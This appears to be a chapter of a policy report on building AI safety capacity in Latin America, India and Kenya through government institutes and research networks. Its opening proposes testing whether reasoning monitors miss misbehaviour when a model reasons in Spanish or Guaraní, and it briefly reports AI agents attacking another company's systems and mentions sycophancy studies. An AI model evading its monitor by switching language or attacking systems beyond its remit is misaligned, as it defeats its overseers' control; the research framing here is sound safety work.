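Some questions about language are also central questions about alignment. Developers need to know whether a model has learned a general principle or only the examples it saw in training, and changing the language is a convenient way to test this. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) examines whether the internal pattern behind a model's refusals in English also controls them in languages such as Bashkir and Tajik. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) makes a similar comparison for sycophancy, a model's habit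 of telling users what they want to hear.

BAISH members already study how to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. They could test whether a monitor that works in English misses the same misbehaviour when the model reasons in Spanish, or in the mixture of Spanish and Guaraní that many Paraguayans speak. An open-weight model and a few hundred dollars would be enough for a first attempt. The result would matter even to a San Francisco developer with no customers in Paraguay, because a model that could evade its monitor by changing language would be dangerous everywhere.

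## Government institutes and international networks

Britain, Japan, Singapore and several other governments have given AI safety institutes the job of checking research findings and advising ministers how to respond. No Latin American government runs such an institute yet. If a researcher in Asunción found that a model could evade its monitor by switching to Guaraní, they could tell the developer or publish a paper, but no public office in Paraguay has the job of checking the result and advising ministers on it.

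### What an institute does

The think tank ITS Rio wrote *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* with support from CEBRI, Brazil's main foreign-policy think tank. The paper reviews eight institutes that governments created between the British AI summit in November 2023 and the Paris summit in February 2025. All eight are part of the state, focus on advanced AI and have no power to regulate. Their staff develop testing methods, help write standards, and bring officials, companies and academics together.

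A government institute could give a small research community the permanent salaries it lacks. Ten staff at $36,000 a year each, the amount BAISH budgets for a senior organiser, plus $150,000 for computing would cost $510,000 a year. That is a small sum for a national government, but the known philanthropic grants to Latin American AI safety, about $1 million in all, would fund it for just two years.

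An institute could also be a regular customer for safety tests. The team in Goiás that built MiJaBench has little academic reason to repeat the test on each new model, but an institute could pay them to do it. Testing a dozen releases a year would cost about $13,000, plus judging and staff time. Ministries could create more paid work by requiring an independent test of any AI system they buy. Setting aside 1% of a $10 million contract would give the testers $100,000.

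Governments also have more authority than volunteer groups when asking AI companies for access to unreleased models, because governments can promise secure premises and prosecute staff who leak. Britain's institute still depends on the companies' goodwill, and Chile would probably not get better terms. Brazil has more bargaining power because it is one of ChatGPT's largest markets.

### Designs for a country that builds no frontier models

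Brazil could build a testing laboratory with its own testers at Inmetro, the national metrology institute, which sets standards for measuring instruments and certifies products such as toys. Inmetro's *Artificial Intelligence Center* describes a new unit meant to help Brazilians safely use products that contain AI. Inmetro's staff already know how to run tests that other laboratories can repeat. But the unit plans to follow demand from industry, and a bank is more likely to ask whether its fraud detector is accurate than whether a frontier model deceives its developers. Tests for deception would therefore need public funding.

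ITS Rio and CEBRI instead propose an advisory body, the AI Safety and Opportunities Institute (AISO). Experts would lead it, and neither the government nor companies would control it alone. It would reuse other countries' testing methods where possible and act as a "hub of hubs", connecting Brazilian research groups with each other and with institutes abroad. Such a body would be cheap and could start quickly. However, advisers who run few tests of their own have to rely on other people's, and an institute outside the state may find it harder to get a permanent budget or confidential access to models.

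Microsoft partly funded the proposal, which recommends that the institute have no regulatory powers. That is a reason to read it carefully, though the existing government institutes have none either. The proposal also claims, less convincingly, that concern about existential threats overestimates the risks. It dates from soon after the Paris summit, when many governments were turning from safety to investment. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Even a country that only uses AI would need advice on agents that behave like that.

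The proposal also repeats criticisms of the first institutes, including that they duplicated the work of standards bodies. The risk of duplication is an argument for putting a Brazilian institute inside Inmetro rather than setting it up separately.

India chose a network of universities. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced a "hub and spoke" institute, in which a small central office brings in universities and companies to carry out projects. Researchers keep their posts and students, and the projects can continue even if the central office is slow to open. But project grants create few permanent posts, and professors working on three-year grants can't easily answer a minister's question within a week.

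A country with few specialists would probably do best to set up a small testing team in an existing public laboratory and give contracts to university groups. The team could answer urgent questions and hold confidential material, while the universities could provide expertise in languages and subjects that a team of ten could not cover.

### Kenya's seat

Kenya is the only African member of the main network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither India nor any Latin American country belongs.

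The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a later meeting in San Diego, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the network's new name and Britain's appointment as coordinator. The new name no longer mentions safety or institutes, so it better fits Kenya, which does not seem to have an institute. Kenya's special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented the country in San Francisco, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

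In 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, compare results fairly, bring out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from NIST, the American standards agency, describes an earlier list of agreed practices for automated tests. Singapore, Canada and France also published papers on open problems around the time of the Seoul meeting, but UK AISI lists none from Kenya.

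The French paper would be useful to a small institute anywhere. It advises evaluators with little time or computing power to first ask who will use the result, for what decision, and which findings would change that decision. They should then run a light test and go further only if it finds something. For example, a Kenyan health ministry choosing a chatbot for pregnant women could start with a few hundred questions in Swahili and pay for a longer study only if the answers were worrying.

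BAISH could follow the same advice without a seat, because the papers are public. Membership mainly gives access to the meetings. The evidence on African scientists who trained in America suggests that introductions made at the meetings could help, but those scientists had colleagues in related fields when they returned home. An envoy has contacts in other governments and probably fewer in laboratories, so Kenya would get more from its seat if it also sent a researcher.

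Such researchers could come from AICEX-Africa, the national AI centre that JKUAT, a public university near Nairobi, set up in December 2025. Its plans cover AI education, research and policy in general rather than safety testing. Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that the government is also working on an AI safety declaration with Australia, Britain and others, with particular attention to children. The article mentions no institute, budget or staff. The continental institute that Segun and colleagues want for Africa also remains a proposal.

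### India's unfinished institute

India announced its institute in January 2025. In March 2026 a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described it as already "working to build AI safety, security, and trust". But in October, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, said the mission would add safety projects to the 13 already in place once the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Both accounts can be true if people are doing the work before the institute legally exists. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article published the same month, treated the institute as something India still lacked.

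Lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. According to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the parent mission was allocated 10,300 crore rupees over five years (a crore is ten million) and spent 19 crore in 2024–25. The government then cut the next year's budget from 2,000 crore to 800 crore, and set aside 1,000 crore, or a little over $100 million, for 2026–27. These three amounts total about 18% of the allocation. The ten-person institute costed above would take about half a percent of the 2026–27 budget.

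At the same event as Shrivastava, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". This is too strong, because researchers at IIT Kharagpur have published sets of harmful questions for testing models. But it is a fair criticism of the government, which seems to have published no test of its own.

India's wider AI policy is also late. On October 8 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. It had still not appeared on December 6, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to these developments. A working institute could have explained them to the ministry.

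### Brazil and Chile

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Brazil said it would create an AI safety institute focused on environmental uses. Almost two years later, the country has no operating institute, and the AISO proposal has no legal mandate or budget.

Many people hoped Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338, would fill the gap, but only the Senate has passed it. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, postponed a planned vote until the two houses could agree, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. On October 1 the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de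 EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). There is no sign that it has voted since.

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338, includes rules for general-purpose models and requires companies to report serious incidents. The version debated in mid-2026 doesn't create a safety institute or fund testing. The reporting rules could still create some work, since someone has to investigate the reports, but the deputies would need to add funding for Brazilian evaluators to do it.

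Chile also has a bill before Congress that would place stricter duties on high-risk uses of AI, help small firms comply, and let companies try out new products under supervision. The International Bar Association notes doubts about whether Latin American countries have the resources to apply laws modelled on the European Union's. Without testers, Chilean officials would mostly be checking the companies' own paperwork.

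Chile has no safety institute, and the government does not appear to have announced one. CENIA, the national AI centre, has the most relevant staff, but it led the work on Latam-GPT and should not be the only organisation evaluating its own model. A testing team at a university would avoid that conflict of interest.

| Country | What exists in December 2026 | Budget for safety | Safety staff | Published government safety tests |
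|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | A seat in the institutes' network and a general AI centre | None found | None found | None found |
| India | An institute announced in January 2025 but apparently not formally constituted | No separate figure found | None found | None found, though 13 projects are in place |
| Brazil | An announced institute, a proposal for another design, and Inmetro's AI centre | None found | None found | None found |
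| Chile | A bill, and a national AI centre without a safety mandate | None found | None found | None found |

Some of these governments may have staff and budgets they have not made public. But an institute is of little use to a student looking for a job or a research group looking for a contact if they can't find its work.

### The Global South network

Many countries will not have an institute soon. Partly for that reason, a group of research organisations launched a network in New Delhi on February 20, 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that speakers at the launch called the network the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International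 Innovation Corps.

Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, announced five projects for the network's first year. The network would build multilingual tests, classify the ways AI harms women, and write guidance for governments that buy AI systems. It would also develop evaluation methods with ITS Rio, starting with effects on jobs, and study whether language models meet doctors' needs. Most of the projects concern harm from AI in everyday use, and none is about loss of control.

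Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what the network might catch. In some African languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A chatbot that missed the meaning could tell a woman in labour that nothing was wrong. Anyone who speaks the language can find such errors easily, and one hospital's list of them could help testers in another country know what to look for.

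Microsoft offered infrastructure and data, but no research grants or salaried posts were announced at the launch. Members therefore have to find their own money, and some of it comes from companies whose products they may want to test. The Global Center on AI Governance lists recent projects under the names of Google, Meta and two philanthropies, the Gates Foundation and Luminate. This does not make the center's work biased, but the network could protect itself by publishing who pays for each evaluation.

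Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras, worried at the launch that too many AI safety networks were starting at once. Each one adds meetings and reports, and the same few people tend to attend all the meetings. He suggested that the networks coordinate and choose problems that need more than one country. Testing AI models in Spanish is a good candidate, because one well-maintained set of private test questions could serve most of Latin America.

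### Seats at larger tables

Twenty Latin American and Caribbean countries have agreed on a regional AI plan. *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, from the news service SciDev.Net, reports that the plan includes a new expert group on disinformation. The group could give a few researchers access to ministers, but the plan doesn't seem to come with any money for safety research.

Brazil has also become a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in 2026 and the United States has not joined. *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (Silva, 2026) describes membership as a hedge between the two powers. WAICO might eventually pay for joint research or share computing power, but there are no known safety grants or posts for Brazilians so far.

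The UN General Assembly established two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. At the launch in New Delhi, Quintin Chou-Lambert of the UN's technology office suggested that the Global South network could present its work at both. A panel member from Brazil could bring local evidence into a global report, but only if someone in Brazil had first paid to collect it.

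The Artificial Intelligence Capacity Development Network, a UN-supported scheme for training and equipment, comes closer to building capacity. It began in Geneva in July 2026, with Kenya's AICEX-Africa among its founders. According to JKUAT, universities, governments and companies contribute in kind, such as by sharing computing power or running courses. These contributions could help a Kenyan student with an experiment but will not pay the student's salary.

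| Body | What members get | Safety research money or posts |
|---|---|---|
| International institutes' network | Meetings, shared testing practice | None found; members pay their own staff |
| Global South network | Joint projects, shared methods, some help from Microsoft | None announced at launch |
| Latin American roadmap | A common plan and an expert group | None found |
| WAICO | Membership of a China-led organisation | None found |
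| UN panel and dialogue | A voice in global reports and debates | None found |
| UN-supported capacity network | Training and possibly computing power | Contributions in kind, mostly for AI in general |
| India's safety projects | Funded work for universities and companies | Project money |

Of these, only India's scheme clearly funds safety research, and it is a national programme. A government that wants safety research posts will have to fund them itself or find a donor, even if it joins international bodies.

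### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for discussing AI safety and incidents. Shrivastava objected that two countries should not settle the rules without India and others. Thigo had said more bluntly in New Delhi that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies".

A Brazilian institute could closely study China's leading open-weight models without anyone's permission, but it would need permission to study the best American models as closely. The US government could cut off even ordinary access to those models, as it did in June 2026. If the institute published everything it found, Chinese models might look worse simply because it could examine them more thoroughly. It should therefore run the same tests on both countries' models through ordinary paid access, and report its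 deeper work on open models separately.

Both governments could still put pressure on an institute through trade or investment. Brazil belongs to WAICO and uses American AI services on a large scale, so a dispute with either government could harm it. This exposure to both may also make its verdicts more believable abroad, provided it sometimes publishes results that each government dislikes.

### New governments and empty institutes

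Chile's President Gabriel Boric launched Latam-GPT in February 2026 and left office the following month. By November, his successor's science ministry had signed an agreement with OpenAI. A new government is entitled to change policy, but researchers cannot plan careers around projects that may end when a president leaves office.

The closure of ESLAI in Argentina suggests that a safety institute will probably last longer inside an organisation that several governments have already needed. Brazil's Inmetro, which dates from the military government in 1973, has outlasted many presidents. In São Paulo, FAPESP's guaranteed budget could offer another kind of protection.

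An institute that exists only in name poses a different danger, because ministers may think they have dealt with AI safety and donors may leave the field to the government. Kenya's seat and India's long-promised institute have some value, since either could become the basis of something larger. But it would be reasonable to judge them by whether they have a published budget and have tested a named model in the past year.

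### Taking people from universities

A well-funded public institute could weaken the field it was meant to support by drawing researchers away from local universities. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a similar effect between countries, in which rich-country companies attract AI researchers from poorer countries with higher pay and better resources. If an institute in Buenos Aires hired five senior computer scientists full-time, the city might gain good evaluators but lose the people who could supervise its next thirty students.

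An institute would do less damage to universities if it hired people who had already left them for banks or software firms, but it would have to pay them more. It could also share staff with universities. Ten researchers who each spent half the week testing models would cost about as much as five full-time ones, and could bring their students into the work. At CONICET, Argentina's national research council, where salaries have fallen sharply, the extra pay might persuade some researchers to stay.

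Shared posts have drawbacks. A company may refuse to show confidential models to someone who also works in an open university laboratory, and an urgent test may clash with exam week. The institute would therefore need two or three full-time staff for confidential work. The rest could split their time between the institute and a university, at least until local universities had trained enough people to fill both sets of posts.
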